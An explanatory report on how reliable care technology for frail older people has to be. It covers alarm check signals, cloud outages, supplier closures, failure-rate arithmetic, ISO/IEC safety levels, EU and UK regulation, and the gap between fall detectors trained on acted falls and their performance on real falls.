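If an alarm reports every hour and the monitoring centre acts after three missed reports, the warning comes two to three hours after a fault, or two and a half hours on average. An alarm that breaks at 12:01, just after its noon report, misses the reports at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, so the warning comes almost three hours after the fault. If it breaks at 12:59, the warning still comes at 15:00, about two hours later. Someone then has to phone or visit, which takes more time.

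It might seem better to act on the first missed report, but messages sometimes go missing by chance. Suppose that 1% of reports are lost at random and that a centre watches 1,000 homes:

| Reports sent | Missed reports before a warning | Longest unnoticed loss | False warnings from 1,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1 | 1 hour | about 240 a day |
| Every hour | 3 | 3 hours | about 1 every six weeks |
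| Every 20 minutes | 3 | 1 hour | about 1 every two weeks |
| Once a day | 2 | 48 hours | about 1 every ten days |

Reporting more often is therefore much better than warning after a single missed report. Reports every 20 minutes limit an unnoticed loss of connection to an hour, the usual threshold for a long lie, with few false warnings, but they use some extra battery power and data. The calculation simplifies real losses, because a broadband fault stops every report at once, but the warning is then correct because the home has lost its connection.

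If alarms had reported hourly and the centre had treated three missed reports as a fault, it would have discovered the two that failed in 2023 within three hours, several days before their owners died. It could then have phoned the owners, and sent someone if nobody answered.

A check signal shows that a device can reach the centre, but not that the pendant's battery is good or that the fall sensor still works. Checking those requires a test of the whole chain, such as pressing the pendant once a month and waiting for the operator to answer. In a storm, a centre may lose contact with hundreds of homes in a few minutes. It then needs a list of who lives alone and cannot get up, so that staff know whom to check first.

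### A cloud outage and a faulty update

Many home devices send sound or measurements to a company's servers, which send back instructions. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power to other companies, disrupted thousands of apps and websites for much of the day. Amazon traced it to an automated system that had left a database's internet address blank, so other services could not find it. Alexa speakers stopped responding, and some owners reported that their alarms did not go off. Ring doorbells and cameras lost their connection. Some owners of Eight Sleep mattresses, which heat, cool and raise the sleeper, found their beds stuck at a high temperature or in an upright position. Eight Sleep later added Bluetooth control for when its servers are down.

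The outage was a nuisance for most owners, but the same outage would remove the 84-year-old woman's tablet reminder and one of her ways of calling for help. Someone who could not get out of an overheated bed without help would be in danger. A bed's safe state is probably flat and at room temperature, and the bed should be able to return to that state without a server.

Faulty updates can do similar damage, because a supplier can send the same mistake to every device within minutes. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. A supplier of care machines can limit the damage by updating devices in a few homes first, waiting before updating the rest, and letting each device return to its previous version if the new one fails. It should also avoid updating a fall detector at night, when a failed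 restart may go unnoticed until morning.

### When a supplier withdraws

Unlike an outage, a supplier's closure can end a service permanently. Moxie, a small companion robot that cost about $800, used its maker's servers to hold conversations. In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round failed and that the robots would stop working. Moxie's users were children, and some parents posted videos of them crying at the news. The company provided a letter to help parents explain the loss. It later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computer.

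Older people can also become attached to robots. *Addressing Potential Pitfalls of SAR Assistance on the Aging Population* (Nault, Smith and Baillie, 2023) cites a study in which some older adults had difficulty when researchers took away Paro, a robotic seal, after 24 hours. One slept badly for a few days. None of these participants had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and they had Paro for only a day. This is thin evidence about the effects of losing a robot after years, but it suggests that the distress can be real.

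The failure of a protective device is worse if its owner does not realise that it has stopped working. A fall detector may still show a green light after its supplier has closed. Before buying one, a family or council should therefore ask how much notice the supplier must give before ending the service, which functions would still work without the supplier's servers, and who would collect or replace the device.

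### Running the software in the home or in the cloud

If the software runs on the device, the device keeps working when the broadband fails and can keep working if its supplier goes out of business. Recordings from a bedroom can also stay in the bedroom, which is one reason Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues favour local processing. They also recommend that core functions keep running when the network drops, and that the system show clearly which services are unavailable. A warning light would be little use to someone with dementia, so the system should also alert a carer.

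Local operation has drawbacks. A small device cannot run the largest AI models, so a local assistant will usually be worse at open conversation and at understanding unusual requests. Better hardware raises the price. A supplier that receives no data from its devices may not notice that a sensor is failing in many homes, and it has fewer examples to improve the software with. If the supplier closes, a local device keeps working, but its existing security flaws remain.

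Whether a function should run on the device or on a server depends on what would happen if it were lost for a day. Fall detection, medication times, the record of doses taken and anything that stops or steers a robot should stay on the device. Conversation can depend on a server, since losing it for a day is disappointing but rarely dangerous. Calling for help can't run on the device alone because it always needs a connection. A detector with both broadband and mobile can use one if the other fails. If both are down, it can still sound a loud alarm in the flat, but this helps only if a neighbour hears it.

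## How reliable is reliable enough

A fall detector can stay powered and connected all year and still miss a fall that leaves its owner on the floor until morning. Whether such a miss is acceptable depends on how much harm it does, how often people fall and how many of them rely on the detector, so a single percentage on the box is not enough to judge by.

### Ways to count failures

A failure rate is the number of harmful failures divided by the amount of use. Engineers usually count failures per hour for a machine that works continuously, such as a radar sensor. Failures per task attempted make more sense for a machine that does separate jobs, such as releasing a dose or lifting someone out of bed. One failure per 1,000 tasks would be excellent for a robot that fetches the newspaper, but at one failure per 1,000 hours, a sensor that runs day and night would fail about every six weeks.

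Evaluating a detector requires two more measures. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, so a detector that catches 18 falls out of 20 has a sensitivity of 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real events. If the same detector raised 60 alarms in total, 18 of them for real falls, its positive predictive value would be 30%. Makers can change how readily the detector raises an alarm, but this usually improves one measure and worsens the other. Because falls are rare, even a sensitive detector may raise mostly false alarms.

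Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when a detector misses every fall. Suppose a woman falls twice a year and her detector decides once an hour whether she has fallen. A broken detector that always decides she has not would be right in 8,758 of the year's 8,760 hours. Its accuracy would be 99.98%, but its sensitivity, the share of falls it detects, would be zero.

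None of these measures includes the severity of the harm. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. But most of those mistakes might be a gripper closing a centimetre off target and trying again. A useful report on a care machine would therefore count failures separately by their effect on the person. For a medication dispenser, that means separate rates for late, missed and double doses, since late and double doses carry very different risks even if both occur 1% of the time.

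### Ten steps that each work 99% of the time

Suppose a robot brings a glass of water in ten steps, from leaving its charger to putting the glass within reach. Each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If a robot's trip has ten steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, about one trip in ten fails. A robot that makes one trip a day would then fail about 35 times a year. For the whole trip to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.9% of the time. A robot that looks impressive in a video of one movement can therefore still fail often enough to be tiresome to live with.

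Real steps are not fully independent. Poor light might make the robot misjudge both the glass and the table. Failures then cluster in the same trips, so fewer trips fail overall. The robot can also notice a mistake and try again. If it corrects nine mistakes out of ten, each step effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole trip succeeds about 99% of the time. The main worry is mistakes the robot can't notice. It can easily detect that its gripper has closed on air, but if it has picked up the wrong box of tablets, it may carry on to the bedside and complete all ten steps.

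### A million people, each lifted six times a day

Suppose that lifting robots serve a million people, lift each of them six times a day, and drop one person per 100,000 lifts. This rate is only an illustration, and no law or standard sets it as a limit. Although 99.999% of lifts would succeed, the robots would drop 60 people a day, or about 22,000 a year. Each user, with 2,190 lifts a year, would have about a 2% chance of being dropped that year.

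One way to judge that figure is to start from the risk to the person and work backwards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that others should impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose that 5% of frail people who are dropped die as a result. At one drop per 100,000 lifts, the yearly risk of death would be about one in 900, roughly 11 times the upper limit. Meeting that limit would require no more than one drop per 1.1 million lifts, and reaching the broadly acceptable level would require no more than one per 110 million.

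The Executive developed these limits mainly for hazards such as industrial sites, and someone who chooses a lifting robot may reasonably accept more risk in return for getting out of bed. The calculation also leaves out the harm of staying in bed. Still, it gives a sense of scale, and suggests that a robot that lifts successfully 99.999% of the time may be far from reliable enough.

### Setting a target

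Engineers who design the safety functions of a machine, such as its emergency stop, rarely calculate a risk of death for each user. They more often use a short scoring method from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It has three parts:

- Severity: is the likely injury slight and temporary, or serious and lasting?
- Exposure: are people near the hazard seldom and briefly, or often and for long periods?
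- Avoidance: could the person get out of the way, or limit the harm?

The required performance level ranges from a to e, where e is the strictest. A hazard needs only level a if it could cause no more than minor injury, people are rarely exposed to it, and they have a reasonable chance of avoiding the harm. Serious injury raises the requirement by two levels, frequent exposure by one, and little chance of avoiding the harm by one. A hazard that could seriously injure someone therefore needs at least level c, even if people are rarely exposed to it.

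Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is a fault that stops the safety function from protecting people, whether or not anyone is hurt. For example, the loss of a robot's obstacle detection counts even if no one is in its way. IEC 62061, a related standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses safety integrity levels (SILs) for the same purpose. The table shows the highest rate each level permits.

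| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | For one machine running all day, one failure every | For a million such machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | below 100 | 14 months | 2,400 a day |
| b | 1 | below 10 | 11 years | 240 a day |
| c | 1 | below 3 | 38 years | 72 a day |
| d | 2 | below 1 | 114 years | 24 a day |
| e | 3 | below 0.1 | 1,140 years | 2.4 a day |

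To qualify a machine for a safety level, designers have to show more than a low enough failure rate. They also have to show, for example, that the machine can detect its own faults and, at the highest levels, that a single fault can't disable the protection.

The levels are set per hour, so the result depends heavily on which hours the maker counts. Suppose each lift takes five minutes. One drop per 100,000 lifts is then one per 8,333 hours of lifting, or 120 per million hours, which is too many even for level a. If the maker counts every hour that the robot is switched on, and the robot does one lift every four hours, the same drops come to 2.5 per million hours, within the range for level c. Counting only the hours of lifting is the honest choice, because the robot can't drop anyone when it isn't lifting. On that basis, level e would permit about one drop per 120 million lifts. The levels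 apply to single safety functions, such as the brake that holds the arm, so a robot with a level e brake could still drop people because of a badly placed strap.

### Why the score is worse for a frail person

If a delivery robot's obstacle detection fails, it may roll into someone's shin at walking pace. A healthy visitor would likely get a bruise. She is in the flat for an hour a week and can step aside. The injury is minor, her exposure is low and she can avoid the collision, so level a is enough.

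The man who lives there is 88 and frail, and the same bump could knock him over and break his hip. He shares the flat with the robot all day, and ISO 13849-1 generally counts exposure as frequent once it exceeds a twentieth of the machine's operating time. He may not hear the robot coming, and he can't step back quickly without risking a fall. If he has dementia, he may also not understand a warning light or find the stop button. The severity of the injury, the exposure and the chance of avoiding harm are all worse, so the hazard moves from level a to level e and the permitted failure rate falls to a thousandth of what it was. Anyone a robot is lifting has almost no chance of avoiding harm, whatever their health.

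The method accounts for frailty only crudely, because each question has just two answers and frailty is a matter of degree. Once a hazard has the worse answer to all three questions, its score stays the same as the person grows weaker, even though a gentler knock is now enough to injure him. A designer who scores the hazard for an average older customer could also set the target too low for the frailest ones, who may be most likely to need the robot.

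Reaching level e is expensive, and it is often better to change the design so that a lower level is enough. A lighter, slower robot with soft edges might only bruise the man, which would reduce the requirement to level c. Safety engineers try such changes before they add sensors and stops. They leave warnings to the user until last, and a warning in the manual is nearly useless to someone with memory problems.

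### Correct hardware, wrong decision

Performance levels mainly concern faults in a machine's safety controls. The fall detector that mistook the woman's struggling for recovery had no fault, so it could have left her on the floor even with level e hardware. Care systems therefore need separate targets for wrong decisions.

Another standard, IEC 61508, allows a loose comparison. For protection that people need no more than once a year, it limits the chance that the protection fails when needed, rather than the number of failures per hour. That chance must be below one in ten for SIL 1, one in 100 for SIL 2 and one in 1,000 for SIL 3. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% misses one fall in ten, so it would not quite meet the lowest level. The comparison is loose because the people over 90 whom Fleming and Brayne followed had more than two falls each on average in a year. More falls give the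 detector more chances to miss one, which strengthens the case for a strict target. However, the stricter the target, the more evidence it takes to prove that a system meets it.

### What the robot standards require

ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots covers wrong decisions. When makers list a robot's hazards, they must consider the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and what could follow from a wrong one. The standard also has a separate clause on hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions, alongside clauses on collisions and batteries. Makers must also consider users' different physical conditions and, at the end, prove that the remaining risk is acceptable.

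Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application, and makers choose how to estimate the risk case by case. In 2014 there were no complete, internationally agreed limits for pain or injury in a collision, and ISO left fuller data on groups such as elderly people to possible future editions. Two makers could therefore both follow the standard, assess similar robots for the same frail man and reach different conclusions.

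A companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes test methods for checking a robot against the 2014 standard. As a technical report, it offers guidance only. The maker decides which tests to run, and with what settings, based on its own assessment of the robot's risks. This flexibility suits machines as different as a leg exoskeleton and a drinks trolley, but a buyer can't assume that two robots "tested to ISO 13482" went through the same tests.

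ISO has been revising the standard for years. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers commercial robots as well as personal care robots. ISO registered the final version for formal approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained in force.

The draft has clauses on power failure or shutdown, loss of power in robots that people wear, and moving a robot in an emergency. The last of these is relevant to the robot stuck in the bedroom doorway. The clause on autonomous decisions covers design, safeguards, information for users, and how to check that the measures work. A compulsory annex sets performance requirements for safety functions, and makers work out the required level from severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoiding harm.

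The draft does less for frail people than one might expect after a decade. It drops the 2014 clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. It also repeats word for word a 2014 footnote that requires makers to consider whether certain published data, such as the speeds at which people approach a machine, suit elderly people and children. The unchanged wording suggests that the committee still had no better data.

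Both editions apply only to robots. The 2014 edition defines a robot as a powered mechanism that moves within its environment, which excludes the fall detector and the voice assistant in the 84-year-old woman's flat, as well as a simple dispenser. IEC's *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) covers robots for "active assisted living", including ones that monitor people or help them move, but it sets performance criteria and does not cover safety requirements. Separating performance from safety works for a robot that plays music, but not for one that detects falls, because failing to notice a fall puts the person at risk.

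Emotional harm gets even less attention. Participants in the study *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) worried about both the emotional and physical safety of robots meant to improve wellbeing. The study found that the 2014 standard does not appear to address emotional safety. The revision has a short clause on mental stress. A standard with fuller provisions on distress might help people who grow attached to a robot and then lose it.

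### European law

ISO standards are voluntary, and makers have to comply only with the law. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) replaces a 2006 directive on machinery and, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, applies from 20 January 2027. It sets safety requirements for machines, including their control systems, and requires an outside body to assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That would matter for a learned monitor like the one Sun and colleagues trained to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

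The draft ISO revision includes an annex that links its clauses to the new regulation. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, makers who follow it are generally presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Because of the delay, makers have to prepare for the new law without the finished standard.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety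 laws (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026).

The amending law moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The official reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, is that applying the AI Act and the machinery rules together might lead to overlaps. The European Commission must instead write the relevant duties into the machinery rules in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, a robot that helps an older person at home has to meet the general safety requirements for machines, but not the AI Act's specific duties.

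Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call this a two-year limbo. Their example is an AI braking system on a forklift truck that fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The same could happen with a care robot, and a frail resident would be less able than a warehouse worker to explain what went wrong. Makers can follow AI standards voluntarily in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. They are right, but the delay is one year rather than two, because the duties for AI in machinery would have started in August 2027 under the original AI Act.

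How the rules treat older machines may matter more in the long run. Systems on the market before the new dates generally have to meet the high-risk duties only if their makers later change the design significantly. Someone who buys a care robot in early 2028 could still be using it in 2035 without those protections. It will also be hard to tell when a software update counts as a significant change.

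The new wording also changes what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or user support generally does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. A medicine reminder can meet this exception, because a missed reminder can lead to a fall for a person with Parkinson's disease. Makers of care machines should not be able to avoid the safety rules by labelling such a reminder user support, and on a fair reading the new wording does not let them.

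None of these laws sets a permitted number of harmful failures per lift or per dose. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems need a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, and makers must state that accuracy in the instructions. The stated figure is useful to buyers unless it uses a measure on which a detector can score well by never raising an alarm.

### When a care machine is a medical device

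Both editions of the ISO standard and the IEC document on assisted living exclude medical devices. In the EU, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes monitoring or treating disease and compensating for a disability. The label, instructions and advertising show what the maker intends. An exoskeleton sold to help healthy pensioners walk further may therefore be an ordinary machine, while nearly identical hardware sold to help people walk after a stroke is a medical device.

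The distinction matters because the maker of a medical device needs clinical evidence and has to report serious incidents. These requirements also give makers a reason to describe their products modestly. A company could sell a bedside sensor for "peace of mind" to the same customers who would buy it to monitor a disease. Regulators can look beyond the label to the advertising, but a frail person who relies on the sensor faces the same danger however the company describes it. A relative or council comparing two similar machines should ask which rules each one meets, because the cheaper one may have less evidence behind it.

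### The United Kingdom

The UK has no clear framework for socially assistive robots in people's homes, such as tabletop companions and voice assistants, according to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*. The university's Massimiliano Zecca co-led the underlying report, *Automating the Home*, published by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Its nine recommendations include legally binding safety standards for homes that draw on ISO 13482, regular testing and certification in varied homes, national monitoring of performance and safety problems, and a dedicated regulator.

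National monitoring looks like the most valuable of these. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing both how many failures occurred and how much people used the machines, and the move to digital phone lines showed how easily such figures go missing. Monitoring would also need to record near misses, because deaths and serious injuries should be too rare to reveal a problem early.

The case for a dedicated regulator is weaker. Different bodies already oversee product safety, medical devices, data protection and social care, all of which are relevant to robots in the home. A new regulator could bring these together, or it could split responsibility for a problem among even more bodies. Giving an existing body clear responsibility for care machines might achieve most of the benefit sooner.

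### Specific limits or general standards

The revised ISO standard has drawn criticism before its publication. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, argues that a robot's safety can't be measured from the robot alone, because the robot and the person change each other's behaviour. For example, a woman who learns that her robot always stops for her may start to walk in front of it or lean on it. A man startled by a robot arm that never touches him may step back and fall.

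Lee objects that the revision acknowledges hazards like these but sets no binding limits, test methods or means of enforcement for them. He adds that the groups writing the standard do not systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots. He asks whose way of walking sets the baseline for normal behaviour, and who decides what risk is acceptable.

This criticism is partly fair. The draft sets performance requirements for a robot's own safety functions, including force control and stopping, but it seems to have nothing as firm for how a person and a robot adapt to each other. Enforcement has to come from lawmakers, because a voluntary standard can't provide it. Lee's point about older people looks strongest, given that the footnote has not changed since 2014.

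There is still a good case for general standards. ISO argues that hazards vary with the robot and with how people install and use it, so each maker has to assess its own machine. Fixed limits can also cause harm. A strict cap on contact force might prevent a robot from supporting someone who is about to fall, and a cap based on tests on healthy adults could give false reassurance about frail ones. General rules are also easier to apply to new machines. Few people in 2014 were planning for humanoid robots in private homes, but a duty to consider wrong decisions covers those robots without amendment.

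Experience with factory robots suggests that detailed safety requirements can come later. ISO published the first edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2006, and the 2025 edition defines the requirements for safety controls in greater detail, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). But factory robots mostly do known tasks around trained adults, and home robots are spreading before comparable experience exists. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Most of the research was about physical safety, and less of it covered standards or software security.

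The most practical approach is probably to combine a general duty to assess risk, covering every machine, with numerical limits for a few dangerous tasks, using tests that include frail people or realistic substitutes for them. Lifting is an obvious candidate for such limits because the task is well defined and a failure is easy to recognise, but it currently falls in a gap between robot standards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, still a working draft in April 2026, would cover requirements common to industrial and service robots, but its stated scope excludes robots that lift or transport people.

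## Data for detecting falls

The maker of a fall detector needs recordings of real falls, some to train the detector and others, kept separate, to test how often it fails. Falls injure a great many older people, but any one person falls so seldom that, until recently, most researchers had fewer than 30 real falls to work with. Most detectors have therefore learned from recordings of volunteers who fell on purpose.

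### Why 100 falls take 100,000 days

FARSEEING, an international research project, began collecting motion-sensor recordings of real falls in 2012. Older people living at home fall about 0.3 times per person-year (one person followed for one year), according to Klenk, Schwickert and colleagues (2016), in *The FARSEEING real-world fall repository*. At that rate, recording 100 falls takes:

100 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 333 person-years ≈ 122,000 days

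Klenk and colleagues round this to 100,000 days of monitoring. If a sensor's battery lasts ten days, someone has to charge and refit sensors 10,000 times. High-risk patients can fall more than three times a year, so monitoring them instead cuts the total to about 12,000 days. Most of the project's falls come from high-risk groups, such as geriatric patients and people with Parkinson's disease. A detector trained on their falls may work less well for a fitter person at home. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions of use.

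By the end of 2015, six institutions had contributed recordings from more than 2,000 people, and the sensors had captured 347 falls. Finding each fall in the recording took a lot of work because people often misremember when they fell. Two experts searched the recordings independently and confirmed 208 falls by 94 people, whose average age was 76. In another 77 recordings, the experts could not find the reported fall.

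Detectors matter most for long lies, which are rarer still. If one fall in five led to a long lie, recording 100 long lies among people living at home would take about 1,700 person-years of monitoring.

### What acted falls leave out

Acted falls are much quicker to collect than real ones. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) used 465 acted falls from a public collection called FallAllD, performed by only 14 volunteers. But the volunteers in such collections are usually young. *SisFall* (2017), which introduced another public collection, noted that all the existing ones contained only young adults.

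Volunteers also know that they are about to fall. Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* that software may learn to recognise "intent-to-fall" cues, such as preparatory movements, instead of the fall itself. In real falls, people hit the ground about 0.6 seconds after losing balance on average, which leaves little time to prepare. Their system tries to predict a fall up to two seconds before impact. It scored 89.0% with full training but only 35.9% on people who were new to it. Those people were also simulating falls, so the score could be even lower on real falls by frail people.

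Acted falls also tend to have hard impacts. Aderinola and colleagues examined the 20 movement patterns that most strongly indicated a fall under one of their methods. In the acted recordings, all 20 had a peak acceleration above 2.5 g (2.5 times the pull of gravity). In real falls, some of the patterns had softer impacts. A woman who slides off the edge of her bed may land gently, so a detector trained only on hard falls could miss her fall.

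Actors who simulate falls usually get up straight away, so their recordings contain little of what follows a serious fall, such as lying still for an hour or repeatedly trying to stand.

These weaknesses have been well known for years, but researchers still rely on acted falls. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review from 2026, describes two wearable systems that distinguished acted falls from everyday movements with 100% accuracy. It also reports that researchers had tested most wearables on healthy volunteers rather than people with dementia.

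### Laboratory scores and real use

Fall detectors can perform much worse in daily life than in the laboratory. The maker of one device reported a sensitivity of about 94%, based on falls acted out by 59 people. When Chaudhuri and colleagues had 18 people wear it in daily life, it detected 25% of their real falls. That figure is rough because so few people wore the device, but other trials also found low detection rates. A pendant worn by 62 nursing-home residents detected only 19% of the falls that staff reported. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) describes both trials.

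Thirteen older fall detection methods caught an average of 57% of 29 real falls and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day (Junca and Junca, 2026, *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*). Broadley, Klenk and colleagues reviewed 22 articles and also concluded that detectors built on acted falls perform poorly on real ones (2018, *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*).

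Tests on young volunteers can also understate how often a detector raises false alarms with older people. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) describes a system that detected 8 of 10 real falls by older adults. The system raised no false alarms in about 28.5 hours of young adults' everyday activity, but it raised some with older people.

### Learning from 143 real falls

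Palmerini and colleagues were the first to train a detector on more than 100 real falls. They used 143 falls from the FARSEEING collection, recorded from 40 people who wore a sensor on the lower back. Whenever the sensor registered a peak above 1.4 g, the software analysed the second before the peak, the second after it and the next 24.5 seconds. It calculated five measures, including the height of the peak and how much the person moved afterwards. The researchers trained the software on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth, so nobody appeared in both groups. They counted false alarms by running it on 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity.

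The best version caught 81% of the falls and raised 0.56 false alarms an hour. Making it more or less cautious changed both figures:

| Falls caught | False alarms per hour | False alarms in a 12-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 64.3% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 81.1% | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 93.7% | 2.78 | 33 |
| 95.1% | 5.56 | 67 |

Palmerini and colleagues concluded that even the best version of the detector raised too many false alarms for a product. At its most cautious setting, it would still give the wearer a false alarm on most days and would miss almost half of the falls.

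An older method with fixed thresholds caught 80% of real falls in its original study, with a false alarm about every 20 hours. On the FARSEEING recordings it caught 30%, with more than one false alarm every 90 minutes. Testing on real falls is therefore not enough if they all come from one group of people.

The measure of movement after the peak is based on the assumption that someone who has fallen moves less than usual. A system that uses it could therefore mistake struggling for recovery, as the bedroom detector did with one woman.

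### Finding a fall in a continuous recording

Researchers often test a detector on short clips, with one cut around each known fall. This is easier than real use, where the detector has to find the fall itself. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, instead ran five methods through continuous 20-minute recordings of real falls, moving forward a second at a time. They compared the results with those from pre-cut clips across 20 combinations of settings, and in six of them the best method differed between the two kinds of test.

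The best method overall caught 75% of the falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour. When the researchers made it more sensitive, it caught 94% with 3.41 false alarms an hour. Palmerini and colleagues had found a similar trade-off five years earlier, although the two studies counted false alarms on different recordings. Both used FARSEEING falls, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier one.

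### From acted falls to real ones

The 2026 study by Aderinola and colleagues measured directly how much is lost when a detector learns from acted falls. It compared six methods using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × predictive value) ÷ (sensitivity + predictive value)

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if sensitivity and predictive value are both high. After training on acted falls, five of the six methods scored between 94 and 98 on acted falls by people who were not in the training data. The same five scored between 37 and 62 on 150 real falls from FARSEEING, and most of them lost far more sensitivity than predictive value. One detected 95% of the acted falls but only 24% of the real ones, because it recognised only the real falls that resembled acted ones.

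The sixth method, which the researchers designed, dropped only from 74 to 67. It relies partly on the force of the impact in units of gravity, which means the same in a laboratory as in a bedroom. It still missed a third of the real falls, and when it was trained on real falls instead, only about half of its alarms were correct. The researchers present it as a way to test an idea and say it is not ready for use.

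Four of the other methods did much better when they were trained on real falls, scoring between 80 and 83. Even these scores overstate how well the methods would work in ordinary life, because every 20-minute recording contained a fall. Hundreds or thousands of hours normally pass between falls, and a false alarm can happen in any of them.

Video models trained on acted falls also perform worse on genuine accidents. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained a video-recognition model separately on several collections of acted falls and tested each version on 1.8 hours of genuine accidents. The version trained on one small collection had a perfect F1 score of 100 on new clips from that collection, but scored 58.8 on the genuine accidents. Another version's score dropped from 72.9 to 16.9.

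Recognising someone already on the floor was harder, and the version with the perfect score dropped from 97.7 to 33.1 on this task. The researchers also tried two general AI models with no special training in falls. These did about as well as the specialised ones at spotting the fall itself, but they often described a fallen person as lying down, at least 95% of the time in one collection. In a care home, this mistake could leave a resident on the floor for a long time after a fall.

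### More data, more varied data or synthetic data

Schneider and colleagues also compared different kinds of training data. They generated 12,000 five-second synthetic clips with an AI video model, varying the people's ages, the settings and the causes of the falls. At first the model often showed people smiling as they fell, and the researchers had to ask for startled or panicked faces. The table shows F1 scores on the genuine accidents:

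| Training data | Spotting the fall | Recognising a person on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest collection of acted falls | 52.3 | 16.6 |
| Eight collections of acted falls | 61.2 | 39.4 |
| Synthetic clips only | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| Acted and synthetic clips | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Acted, synthetic and some genuine accidents | 76.0 | 53.6 |

Variety in the footage helped more than volume. Using all eight acted collections instead of just the largest added only about a quarter to the hours of footage, but it doubled the number of people, from 50 to 101, and brought in many more rooms and camera angles. Synthetic clips did slightly better than all the acted falls together and were particularly useful for showing people who stay on the floor. The largest gain came from genuine footage. Training on about a tenth of the researchers' 818 accident videos, or roughly 80 clips, raised the score for spotting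 falls by about ten points.

These results may not carry over fully to elder care. The synthetic clips and the accident videos both include many outdoor scenes, which probably explains part of the advantage of synthetic data. The accident videos also substitute for footage of frail people falling, which the researchers considered unethical to collect. For a bedroom detector, the equivalent of those 80 clips would be clips of real falls in bedrooms.

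The 2026 comparison by Aderinola and colleagues supports the view that training on a modest number of real falls greatly improves a detector. Five of the six methods were close to useless when trained on only two real falls. All six came close to their best scores with 28 to 56, and adding the rest of the 112 available falls helped little. The extra falls came from the same collection, however, so this does not show that 50 are enough for every detector. Fifty falls from people with a different illness might have helped more.

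False alarms are a separate problem, and the data for reducing them is not scarce. Ordinary movements trigger them, such as sitting down heavily or bending to pick something up, and one volunteer can supply thousands of hours of recordings of daily life in a year. Recording the ordinary days of frail people, in the kind of home where the detector will work, is probably the cheapest way to improve detection.

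### A general model with no fall training

General AI models might reduce the need for fall recordings, because they can judge a video without special training. Junca and Junca, whose company makes a home monitor, tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on footage from a thermal camera, which shows body heat but not faces. They compared it with two conventional detectors trained on falls acted out in a laboratory. The conventional detectors caught nearly every new laboratory fall, but in an occupied bedroom one raised 14 false alarms a day and the other 24.

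Gemini raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life, but it detected only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. Under its instructions, a person going out of view did not count as a fall. When Junca and Junca removed that sentence, Gemini detected all nine falls and still raised no false alarms in ordinary life, although it labelled people who deliberately lay down on the floor as having fallen.

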